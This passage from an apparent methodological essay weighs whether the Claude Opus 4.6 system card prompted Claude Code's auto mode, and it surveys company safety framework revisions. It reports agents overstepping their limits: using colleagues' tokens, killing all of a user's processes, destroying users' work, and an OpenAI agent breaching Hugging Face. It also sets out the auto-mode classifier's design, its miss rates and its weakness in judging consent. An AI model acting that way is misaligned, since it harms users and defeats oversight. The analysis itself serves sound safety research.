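Fairfield and Charman warn against treating "the claim is false" as a single explanation. Suppose the remaining 0.70 of prior probability is split between an existing plan (0.40) and defence against prompt injection (0.30). The probability that the company would cite the finding is 0.08 if it had already planned the control and 0.01 if it built the control to defend against prompt injection. The weighted average is 0.05, as in the table. After the citation, the claim has a probability of 0.81, the existing plan 0.17, and defence against prompt injection less than 0.02. The existing plan is therefore the rival explanation most worth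 investigating.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The citation makes the claim ten times as likely relative to its rivals, so it is worth 10 decibels, well short of that threshold.

### Five pages with the same statement

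Suppose the company's explanation appears in an engineering post, then in a release note, a documentation page, a news article that quotes the post, and the next system card. If the post has a likelihood ratio of 10, it raises the probability from 0.30 to about 0.81. The other four sources are likely to repeat the explanation whether or not it is true, so their likelihood ratios are close to one and the probability should stay near 0.81. Treating all five as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would wrongly raise it to above 0.9999.

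The general rule is to estimate how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. This applies even when the source found first can't have influenced the next one. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a December interview that matches a newspaper article from May. The interview can't have affected the article, but the person interviewed may have read it. A researcher who has already heard the interviewee's account should therefore be less surprised to find the article, and give it less weight as confirmation.

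One way to judge whether a page adds evidence is to consider whether it could have contradicted the original statement. A code commit from before the engineering post could have shown a different purpose, so a match is useful, whereas a documentation page copied from the post would match even if the post were wrong.

Weak clues also add up to less when they depend on one another. Mahoney notes that a false hypothesis may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by chance but is less likely to pass several. Five independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.93. If all five came from the same statement, they would raise it to only 0.46.

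### What a company's explanation is worth

When a company explains why it built a control, the researcher has observed only that the company gave that reason. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman recommend naming the source when describing the evidence. They imagine a presidential adviser who claims that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. Another explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. If there had been bribes, the adviser would have a motive to tell the same story, so the story is weaker evidence against bribery than it first appears.

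An AI company can also benefit from crediting a finding, because this can make its safety tests look useful and the company look responsive, even if it had already planned the control. It may leave out a real cause that is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit. In the worked example, a citation had a probability of 0.05 if the claim was false. A researcher who thought 0.25 was more realistic would get a likelihood ratio of 2, and the citation would raise the claim's probability from 0.30 to only 0.46.

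An explanation deserves more weight when the company would have been unlikely to give it if it were false. An admission that a control followed an embarrassing failure outsiders didn't know about is stronger evidence than a general remark about learning from tests. Engineers' notes from before the release are also valuable, because the engineers had less reason to make the decision look good to the public. Specific explanations are easier to check against other records. But an honest explanation can still be wrong, since the person who wrote it may not have taken part in the decision or may remember a simpler version of it.

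A missing explanation is weaker evidence than a stated one. With the original invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that the company would not cite the finding if the claim were true, and a 95% chance if it were false. The lack of a citation would therefore lower the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 18%.

### Objections to the method

Nobody can measure how often a company would cite a finding that had no influence, so careful researchers may choose different numbers. Fairfield and Charman accept that probabilities in this kind of research "cannot be unambiguously specified", but argue that the calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. For example, two researchers might agree on a citation's likelihood ratio but start with priors of 0.10 and 0.50. They would then reach 0.53 and 0.91, and their disagreement would come entirely from their priors.

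Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratio so that readers can supply their own priors. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends the broader Bayesian approach against published doubts about how to apply it and whether it is worth the effort. For product controls, a rough likelihood ratio with reasons is probably more informative than a final probability to two decimal places.

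The calculation also can't include an explanation that nobody has thought of. Suppose a large customer had asked for the control, and the company preferred to credit its own finding. If this explanation gets a prior of 0.20, the others shrink in proportion, and the claim's prior falls from 0.30 to 0.24. If the company would cite the finding with probability 0.4 in that case, the claim's probability after the citation is 0.53, compared with 0.81 without this explanation.

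The same problem affects arguments by elimination. Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the evidence rules out two suspects in the death of a racehorse's trainer, leaving the horse. An investigator who hadn't considered the horse might have accused the wrong suspect. Fairfield and Charman recommend redoing the analysis whenever a new explanation appears. This can't help with explanations nobody thinks of, so any conclusion is only a comparison between the explanations considered.

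Another objection is that the four tests make evidence sound more conclusive than it is. Mahoney describes necessity and sufficiency as ideals that researchers don't always achieve. If the generalisation behind a hoop or smoking-gun test is only usually true, it becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. Collier calls the distinctions a useful heuristic and shows that the same clue can fall under different tests, depending on the researcher's assumptions. For example, an unusual surgical knife found with the trainer could prove that he meant to harm the horse, or only make it more plausible.

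Fairfield and Charman go further and consider the categories unnecessary, because evidence varies by degree. They criticise a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.05 otherwise, a likelihood ratio of only 4, or 6 decibels. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, an appendix to their article, uses explicit probabilities in place of the tests Fairfield used in an earlier study of taxation. The tests still seem useful for planning a search, since a researcher using them must decide in advance which records could defeat a claim, but likelihood ratios are better for weighing the evidence found.

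### Evidence about a single cause

A deeper objection is that records of what happened can't establish what would have happened otherwise. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) discusses a version by the philosopher Rosa Runhardt, who argued that proving each event in a chain happened doesn't prove that one caused the next. To test whether it did, she recommended comparing the case with similar ones in which the supposed cause was absent. Wang replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find, and that a single case can contain relevant evidence because different causes tend to produce outcomes with different features.

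His main example is the sociologist Vesla Weaver's study of punitive US crime laws from the 1960s and early 1970s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain racial control. Rival explanations were that politicians were responding to rising crime or to public resentment. Wang identifies three kinds of features that favour Weaver's explanation:

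- **Content:** Amendments sent federal money for law enforcement through state governments instead of directly to cities. Angry voters were unlikely to have asked for such a technical change.
- **Timing:** Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a political priority, shortly after the civil rights victories.
- **People:** The politicians who promoted the laws had earlier opposed civil rights legislation.

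For a product control, the corresponding features are what it blocks, when each part appeared and who worked on it. A rule that covers an odd detail of an incident is better evidence that the incident led to the control than a general check on deletions is, provided that customers and attackers gave the company no other reason to cover that detail. Wang calls his approach a partial solution. Its predictions depend on background assumptions, such as what a control built for another reason would have looked like.

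He also discusses pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would have produced anyway. Suppose a finding prompted a company to ship a control in May, but customer complaints would have led it to ship the same control in June. The finding caused the May release, so the researcher can claim that it affected the timing, but not that the control's existence depended on it.

### Grading the link

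The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence for it. This scale has five grades, each of which normally requires the evidence for the grades below it:

| Grade | What the researcher has established | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coincidence in time | the control appeared after the company knew of the behaviour | "The control followed the finding." |
| 2. Matching content | the control covers specific details of the finding that the rivals don't predict | "The control's design is consistent with a response to the finding." |
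| 3. Stated link | the company has said that the finding influenced the control | "The company attributes the control to the finding." |
| 4. Supported link | a separate record, such as a dated commit, confirms a step between the finding and the control | "The finding probably influenced the control." |
| 5. Corroborated cause | independent records confirm the main steps, and none of the named rivals explains the evidence as well | "The finding led to the control." |

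Each grade applies to one causal claim, so a finding may have a stronger link to a control's design than to its existence. The claim that the GitHub incident led Claude Code to later block reading of the host machine's credentials gets only grade 1, because a defence against prompt injection could look the same. Operator's confirmations get grade 3, because OpenAI linked them to its 100-prompt test, but the card has no separate record of that decision.

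A company's statement shouldn't raise the grade if stronger records contradict it. In the worked example, the researcher should report that the company attributes the control to the finding, but work on the control appears to have begun before the company knew of the behaviour.

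## Did the Claude Opus 4.6 system card lead to Claude Code's auto mode?

Anthropic connects auto mode to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in its engineering post on the feature. There, Anthropic describes agents "taking initiative in a way the user didn't intend" and writes that it documented this pattern in sections 6.2.1 and 6.2.3.3 of the card. The launch announcement does not cite the card.

Anthropic may have cited the card because the finding prompted auto mode, or because the card was a convenient public description of a problem its engineers already knew from their own records. The order of events, the incidents in each document and the classifier's test data help distinguish between these explanations.

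### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| before February 5 | Anthropic staff use early versions of Opus 4.6 and report unwanted behaviour |
| February 5 | Anthropic publishes the card |
| probably before March 12 | a news site reports that auto mode is coming |
| March 24 | Anthropic announces auto mode and adds it to the documentation |
| March 27 | Claude Code's release notes mention auto mode for the first time |
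| undated | Anthropic publishes the engineering post |

The engineering post calls auto mode "a new mode" and directs readers to its documentation, so the post probably appeared around the launch or soon after.

The earliest mention of auto mode in these records is Ullah's news item, *Anthropic launches Claude auto mode to cut coding interruptions*, which said the feature would arrive "no earlier than March 12, 2026". The item is undated, but it mentions Opus 4.6's coding results, so Ullah probably wrote it between early February and March 12. It is a weak source, and at one point it treats April 2025 as a future date. But its warnings about extra cost and delay match those in Anthropic's later announcement, which suggests that Ullah had seen an official notice.

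If Ullah was right, Anthropic was considering a release as early as 35 days after it published the card. To be ready by then, it would have had to collect test data, compare several designs and write the classifier's rules. A company that sometimes releases two versions of Claude Code in a day might manage this, but it seems more likely that the work began before February 5. An earlier start would make it less likely that the card's publication led to auto mode, though the behaviour staff had already seen could still have done so.

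The release notes are less helpful. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), a weekly summary, lists auto mode among the features of versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.85. But Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.1.83 to March 25, a day after the launch, and has no entry for auto mode under any of the three versions. The changelog first mentions the feature under version 2.1.86, where Anthropic changed a message from "temporarily unavailable" to "unavailable for your plan", so an earlier version must have contained the old message. An entry from March 17 also includes the phrase "auto mode", but it concerns split windows in the terminal program iTerm2.

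The Claude Code packages could give an earlier date. *Claude Code System Prompts* collects the instructions that the software company Piebald extracts from each published package. Its list from June 2026 includes a prompt for a "security monitor" that closely resembles the classifier Anthropic describes. Piebald also keeps a changelog covering 216 versions, where a researcher could look for the first version with this prompt. The prompt could have appeared weeks before the launch, because developers often ship unfinished features switched off. If the first version with the prompt is older than the first internal use of Opus 4.6, that model's behaviour can't have been the reason for building the classifier, though Anthropic could still have changed the classifier's rules because of it.

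### The findings in the card

Section 6.2.1 covers Anthropic's own use of Opus 4.6 before release. The case of the borrowed GitHub token was one of several incidents that Anthropic reported there:

- The agent needed a tool for searching the company's internal knowledge base. It found a login token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post a question in a public channel from the user's account.
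- It used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required setting a variable whose name warned that anyone who misused it would be fired.
- It thought that a process it had started was broken, and shut down all of the user's processes on that system.
- It took "aggressive action" in a code repository and destroyed changes the user had already made.

Anthropic had deliberately given the agent broad permissions in the Slack case, so the agent could use the token without bypassing any restriction. Its mistake was to misjudge what the user would have wanted.

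Staff can only report behaviour they notice, so Anthropic also used a monitor based on Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code, then analysed the flagged actions with help from Sonnet 4.5. It found occasional incidents of the same kinds, along with weak security choices such as granting broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, but nothing more serious. Anthropic did not say how many actions were flagged or estimate how many the monitor missed, so the result shows that the behaviour recurred but not how often.

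Outside customers who tried early versions also reported "sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness". When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts, overeager behaviour was among the most common kinds of concerning behaviour it found.

The results of the formal coding tests were more favourable. Anthropic wrote more than one hundred realistic coding scenarios and had Opus 4.5 grade each agent from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the quality that measured whether an agent avoided taking destructive or irreversible actions without proper caution. It was more consistent in checking conditions before running commands, and it warned users about possible data loss and resisted requests to skip safety checks. Extra instructions to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved the safety scores.

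An agent can be more careful on average and still occasionally do something reckless, so these results are consistent with the incidents. But they make the card a less obvious reason to add a new control to Claude Code. A reader who saw only the coding scores would expect Opus 4.6 to need less supervision than its predecessor.

Anthropic found the increase in overeager behaviour in tests of graphical computer use, in which the agent works through a screen as a person would (section 6.2.3.3). The invented emails came from these tests. In another case, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, and the model created both the repository and the issue. It also ran its own code to get around broken web pages, even though Anthropic had told it to use only the graphical interface. In the same tests, though, it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take obviously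 illegitimate shortcuts that Anthropic had planted, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login page. The evidence that Opus 4.6 misused credentials therefore comes mainly from everyday work.

Anthropic noted in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that no increase in misaligned behaviour affected its deployment assessment, and it described overeagerness in graphical computer use only as an area that needed more work. This doesn't rule out a link to Claude Code's later auto mode, but the card would have been much stronger evidence for one if Anthropic had made the release conditional on a permission check.

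For coding, Anthropic had already changed Claude Code by February 5, too early for that change to be auto mode. It mentioned the change alongside better prompting, which suggests that it revised the agent's standing instructions, and Piebald's changelog might show which lines. Although Anthropic did not name the change, the change has a stated link to the finding, which is grade 3 on the scale.

### How auto mode decides

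When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code first drops any of the user's own permission rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the command line. According to Anthropic, it then handles each proposed action in one of three ways:

1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions covered by the user's remaining rules.
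2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those with version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6 and works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons before answering. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second, which saves time and money.

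The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approving the agent's plan. It also removes tool output, because hostile instructions usually arrive through it.

The classifier compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, then with a short list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and Anthropic writes that these rules about intent are the defence against overeager behaviour. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, and a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

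When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After repeated blocks, Claude Code prompts the user to decide, or stops the session if no user is present.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The set of synthetic attempts covers exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outsider.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
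|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' use of Claude Code | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 in the first set, but let through a larger share of the dangerous actions in the other two. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to 9 misses in 52, and with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

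In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging authorisation, which matters most for overeager behaviour.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so its result may look better than it would on new cases.

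### Comparing the incidents

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, and the engineering post draws its examples from there. Some overlap in kind with the incidents in the card:

| Incident in the card | Closest example in the engineering post | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| agent couldn't log in to GitHub, so it found and used another person's token | agent met a login error and searched settings files for other tokens | the agent in the post searched for tokens, but Anthropic doesn't mention any use |
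| agent used a tool despite a warning in a variable's name | agent retried a failed deployment with a setting that skipped the safety check | different tool and different warning |
| agent shut down all of the user's processes | agent tried to delete the job whose name best matched the user's request | the job might have belonged to someone else |
| agent destroyed a user's changes in a repository | agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction | different kind of loss |

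The post also describes incidents with no close counterpart in the card. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In others, agents tried to alter a production database or prepared to share a script through a public service. Nothing in the post resembles the card's examples of the invented emails or the Slack message.

No pair of examples clearly describes a single event. Anthropic adapted the longer examples for publication and may have changed identifying details, so the two token searches could be versions of one incident. But the database and cluster incidents can't have come from the published account of Opus 4.6, so the post must have drawn on other records.

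This supports the explanation that the card and auto mode had a common source. Staff saw agents overstep, and their reports went into internal records. Anthropic then used such records for the card and, separately, for auto mode. On this explanation, the card describes the behavior that led to auto mode, but auto mode could have taken the same form if Anthropic had never published the card.

The post includes no rule for any of the card's unusual incidents and no test set taken from its coding scenarios. If the published card had shaped the classifier, the post would probably include something like these. Anthropic tested the classifier on employees' sessions, so the card's new test suites were not visibly a step between the behaviour and the control.

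Anthropic's citation of the system card is weak evidence that its publication prompted auto mode, because Anthropic would also have had a reason to cite the card if the internal log had prompted the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a citation is 0.6 if the publication prompted auto mode and 0.5 if the internal log did. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which would raise a probability of 0.30 that the publication was responsible to only 0.34. The wording fits slightly better with the internal log being the source of both the card's finding and auto mode, since Anthropic wrote that it had "documented this pattern" in the card and did not say the card led to any decision.

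The evidence for a common source is also incomplete, because in the card Anthropic mentions solicited reports, informal feedback and the monitor, but no incident log. The log may contain those reports, or a different team may keep it for a different purpose. Anthropic doesn't say in the post which models the logged incidents involved or when they happened, so some could be older than Opus 4.6. The monitor in the card might have flagged some of the 52 test cases. Dates and model names for those cases would show how closely the two sets of records overlap.

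Shared staff could also connect the system card to auto mode. The engineering post names its author, John Hughes, and thanks ten colleagues. If any of them had also worked on the behavioural tests for Opus 4.6, they could have carried knowledge directly between the two projects well before publication.

### A citation to tests of a different kind of agent

The post cites section 6.2.3.3, which concerns graphical computer use, although auto mode governs a coding tool. It doesn't cite section 6.2.3.2, which covers the coding tests and the improvement in avoiding destructive actions. Anthropic may have chosen the section that described overeager behaviour most clearly, or avoided one that weakened its case for a new control. Either way, the cited section is evidence that Anthropic's models sometimes overstep, but it can't show that coding agents had become worse.

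The findings had some relevance to Claude Code by the week of the launch, since Anthropic's summary for that week also lists "computer use built in" among the product's new features. But the engineering post has no example of an agent clicking through a screen, and Anthropic describes no test of the classifier on such actions.

Section 6.2.3.3 reports that instructions discouraging overeager behaviour failed to reduce it in graphical computer use. This is one possible reason for a separate classifier, since a company that can't fix a tendency through instructions has more reason to check each action from outside the model. But instructions did help in coding, and Anthropic doesn't make this argument in the post.

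### Grading the four claims

Staff observations and the card's publication need separate grades on the five-grade scale, where 1 is a coincidence in time and 3 is a link the company has stated.

| The finding influenced... | Staff observations | Publication of the card |
|---|---|---|
| whether Anthropic built auto mode | 1 | 1 |
| how auto mode works | 3 | 1 |
| when it shipped, and to whom | 1 | 1 |
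| whether it is on by default | 1 | 1 |

The claim that the behaviour described in the system card led Anthropic to build auto mode passes a hoop test only if staff saw that behaviour before work on auto mode began. The public records don't date either event precisely enough to show this, and they contain no direct evidence of a link. Anthropic's launch announcement presented auto mode as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions, and as a safer option than turning off all permission prompts. It didn't mention any incident or system card.

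Press coverage can't settle whether the system card led to auto mode. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* both describe the problem as prompts that delay work, but both were reporting on Anthropic's announcement, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Ullah's item is slightly more useful because it gives the same reason and probably predates the launch, which makes it less likely that Anthropic chose this explanation at the last minute.

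Anthropic would have had some reason to add a check even if its incident log had been empty, since it already warned users that running without permissions was dangerous. The engineering post might suggest a stronger link between the incidents and auto mode, because it first explains that users tire of approving prompts, then describes the incident log, and then introduces auto mode. Whether Anthropic would have built auto mode without the incidents depends on how strong its other motives were, including convenience and defence against attackers.

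The evidence is much better for how auto mode works. Anthropic states that it tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples from internal model testing. It also writes that its examples from the log show what "auto mode is designed to block". In both statements, Anthropic attributes features of auto mode to behaviour that staff had observed.

Some details fit this explanation better than they fit the alternatives. In the computing job case, the user said "cancel my job" and the agent guessed which job from its name. No attacker was involved, so a filter built only to stop hostile instructions would be unlikely to flag that guess. Such a filter would also be unlikely to include the rule that a question isn't an instruction.

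Anthropic also used the set of 52 cases to decide how cautious the first stage should be. When it tried letting the classifier read the agent's messages and tool outputs, performance on these cases fell. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the classifier's input. Because Anthropic used the test set to make these choices, it must have observed at least some of the behaviour before it finished the design.

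Anthropic hid the agent's explanations partly because of the observations, but it also had a theoretical reason and might have hidden them without the test. The tuning of the first stage depends more directly on the cases.

Records outside the engineering post confirm what the control covers. Anthropic's launch-day documentation, quoted on Willison's blog, listed actions that "escalate beyond the task scope" among those the classifier blocks. In June, Piebald summarised the extracted prompt as a guard against "prompt injection, scope creep, and accidental damage". These records show that the shipped product matched Anthropic's description, but not why Anthropic wrote the rules. A dated prompt change soon after a dated incident would raise the link to grade 4.

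The evidence that the card's publication influenced the design rates only grade 1. The credential rule resembles the GitHub incident, but that resemblance is just as likely if the design drew on the internal log instead of the published card.

Auto mode came out 47 days after the card and 12 days after the earliest date in Ullah's item. Anthropic hasn't publicly linked either interval to the findings. It first released auto mode on one plan, as a research preview. If it had seen overeager behaviour in Opus 4.6 as urgent, it might have offered the check to everyone who used that model in Claude Code. But companies often stage releases for ordinary reasons, so the limited release is only slight evidence against urgency.

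At launch, auto mode worked only with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction and included a second model, so it may not have been a response to a finding about Opus 4.6. Claude Code Digest claims, without citing a source, that older models couldn't reason well enough to supervise themselves.

Auto mode was off by default at launch, and on the desktop app it stayed off until someone changed the organisation's settings. Anthropic warned that the classifier might still allow risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, which would be a good reason for that caution, but the announcement doesn't mention the figure. Anthropic relied on later evidence when it made auto mode the default in August, so the system card's February findings have no stated role in either decision.

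## What do revisions of company safety frameworks add?

The public records don't show how Anthropic got from the behaviour its staff saw in Opus 4.6 to the decision to build auto mode. A safety framework could supply such a missing step. If a finding leads a company to change a rule in its framework, and the new rule requires a control, a researcher may be able to document both links separately. Frameworks suit this because companies usually number and date each version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks it covered.

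### Testing the two steps

Suppose the invented company whose agent deleted files outside its working folder had added a framework rule in April, after the system card but before the control, requiring approval for such deletions.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding changed the rule | the company changed the rule after staff saw the deletions, and gave them as its reason | a draft of the rule is older than the deletions, or a new law required it |
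| The rule required the control | the new version demands approval for these deletions and the old one didn't | engineers were already building the control, or something else would have satisfied the rule |

If a researcher gives the first step a probability of 0.6, and the second a probability of 0.5 if the first holds, the probability of the whole chain is 0.3. If either step did not happen, the finding could still have led to the product control by another route, because engineers can respond to a finding without waiting for a new rule.

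A finding can also trigger an existing rule, and a revision log won't show this. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. The link from rule to safeguard is explicit, but the finding concerns capability, and OpenAI didn't have to revise anything.

Even when a framework's rule is triggered, the expected control may not follow. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could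 also act autonomously over long periods. A researcher who assumed from the classification that the safeguards were in place would have been wrong.

Anthropic's closest example of a complete chain ended in a document. The company had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so it promised the sabotage risk reports already mentioned and published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, a new version of its framework required regular Risk Reports. On its policy page, Anthropic explicitly connects the difficulty, the promise and the February report, but doesn't say that they led to the new requirement.

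### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through nine versions between September 19, 2023 (version 1.0) and July 8, 2026 (version 3.4). In November 2026, version 3.4 was still the newest in METR's *Published company policies*, an index of framework versions. Five of the nine date from 2026:

| Version | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 24) | complete rewrite, with public safety goals and regular Risk Reports | one company's restraint can't keep overall risk low if competitors go ahead without strong safeguards |
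| 3.1 (April 2) | definition of the AI research threshold, use of staff feedback on Risk Reports, freedom to pause development | readers had found some wording unclear |
| 3.2 (April 29) | more power over external reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company | none |
| 3.3 (May 26) | threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, rules for reports on single models | the new threshold better matches the threat |
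| 3.4 (July 8) | AI research threshold again, scope of Risk Reports, disclosure of redactions, who may see full reports | the threshold was hard to define, and a growing company needs to restrict some information |

No entry concerns unauthorised agent actions or product permissions, and Anthropic kept the same numbered sections and subsections from version 3.0 to version 3.4. However, a small edit in the body of a policy might not show in its headings or summaries. Anthropic publishes redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 3.1 to 3.3, so anyone can check those revisions line by line.

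The entries from 2023 to 2025 deal with capability thresholds, testing schedules and security. One from October 2024 comes closest to addressing agents' conduct. In it, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests. The rule still concerned what a model could do, not whether an agent stays within a user's instructions.

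Auto mode launched on March 24, between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy, and became the default in August, after version 3.4. Anthropic added an entry to its policy page on the day of the launch, but it was about how employees can report violations of the policy. No version of the policy requires a permission classifier, so the policy can't be the link between the Opus 4.6 findings and auto mode.

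A finding's absence from a framework log barely weakens the case that it led directly to a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding has a 2% chance of appearing in the log if it led to a control and a 1% chance if it didn't. Its absence would then lower the probability of a direct link from 30% to 29.8%.

### Why permission controls fall outside the rules

Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, which it describes as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and harms of similar severity. Overeager behaviour like borrowing a colleague's GitHub token falls far below the policy's nearest threshold. That threshold covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, some capacity for subterfuge, and the plausible ability to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

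Other companies set similar limits. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found that the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework included misalignment, and Naver's and xAI's included loss of control. None of the twelve listed an agent exceeding a user's permission as a separate threat.

Crossing a major threshold doesn't necessarily affect product permissions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, at least one outside reviewer must then examine any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers such models. The policy also sets out plans for security, internal monitoring and alignment tests,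 but doesn't require a new permission prompt for customers.

The same episode shows why a system card is a poor guide to which rules apply. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, says Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's overall progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that models from July 15 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

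Anthropic's Risk Reports are a more promising place to look for agent controls than its safety framework. Anthropic has to describe its safeguards in each report and discuss noteworthy changes in the next, three to six months later. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on sandboxing and blocking classifiers for agents used inside the company. If Anthropic weakened one of these controls, the next report should mention it, even if the framework's wording stayed the same. But the requirement applies to safeguards against catastrophic risks, so a change to a default setting for customers might never appear.

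Anthropic also keeps a record of its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One former goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic completed this goal on October 6, 2026 and removed it from the current list on October 19, so a researcher who used the removal to date the work would be 13 days late. The goal concerned chemical and biological weapons and has no bearing on auto mode, but researchers could use the same record to date a goal for agent controls if Anthropic set one.

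### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent acted far outside its authority while trying to complete a test, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The consequences were serious, and on August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

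OpenAI paused some work and introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing while its revised framework was still unfinished, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The revised framework therefore can't have required these measures, but it may make the controls permanent, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes as the bigger test of the revision. In that case, the finding would have come first, then the controls, then the rule, and a researcher who assumed that the framework led to the controls would have the causation backwards.

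The rewrite also had possible causes other than the breach. OpenAI had recently determined that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and much of the framework dated from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's position that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to Hugging Face. Either the breach or Astra's capabilities could explain a rule on network isolation in the finished version, but a rule on agents that exceed their instructions would point more clearly to the breach.

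So far the revision hasn't changed the main limit of framework evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the announced measures govern OpenAI's own development work and include monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI could apply all of them without changing what a Codex user has to approve.

Rules about an agent's conduct may also change outside safety frameworks. On October 29, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The first of its five values is faithfulness to human intent, which requires a model to work out what people want instead of following instructions literally. This value is more relevant to overeager behaviour than anything in the framework revisions above. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports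 that OpenAI conceded current models don't yet fully follow the new text. The Model Spec sets an aim for training, so a claim about a product control would still need separate evidence.

### Gaps in the change lists

Anthropic lists changes to its safety policy in the policy itself and on its website, and the lists don't always match. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The policy's changelog includes this decision and the reason, which was to avoid unnecessary complexity. The website summary includes only the replacement commitment.

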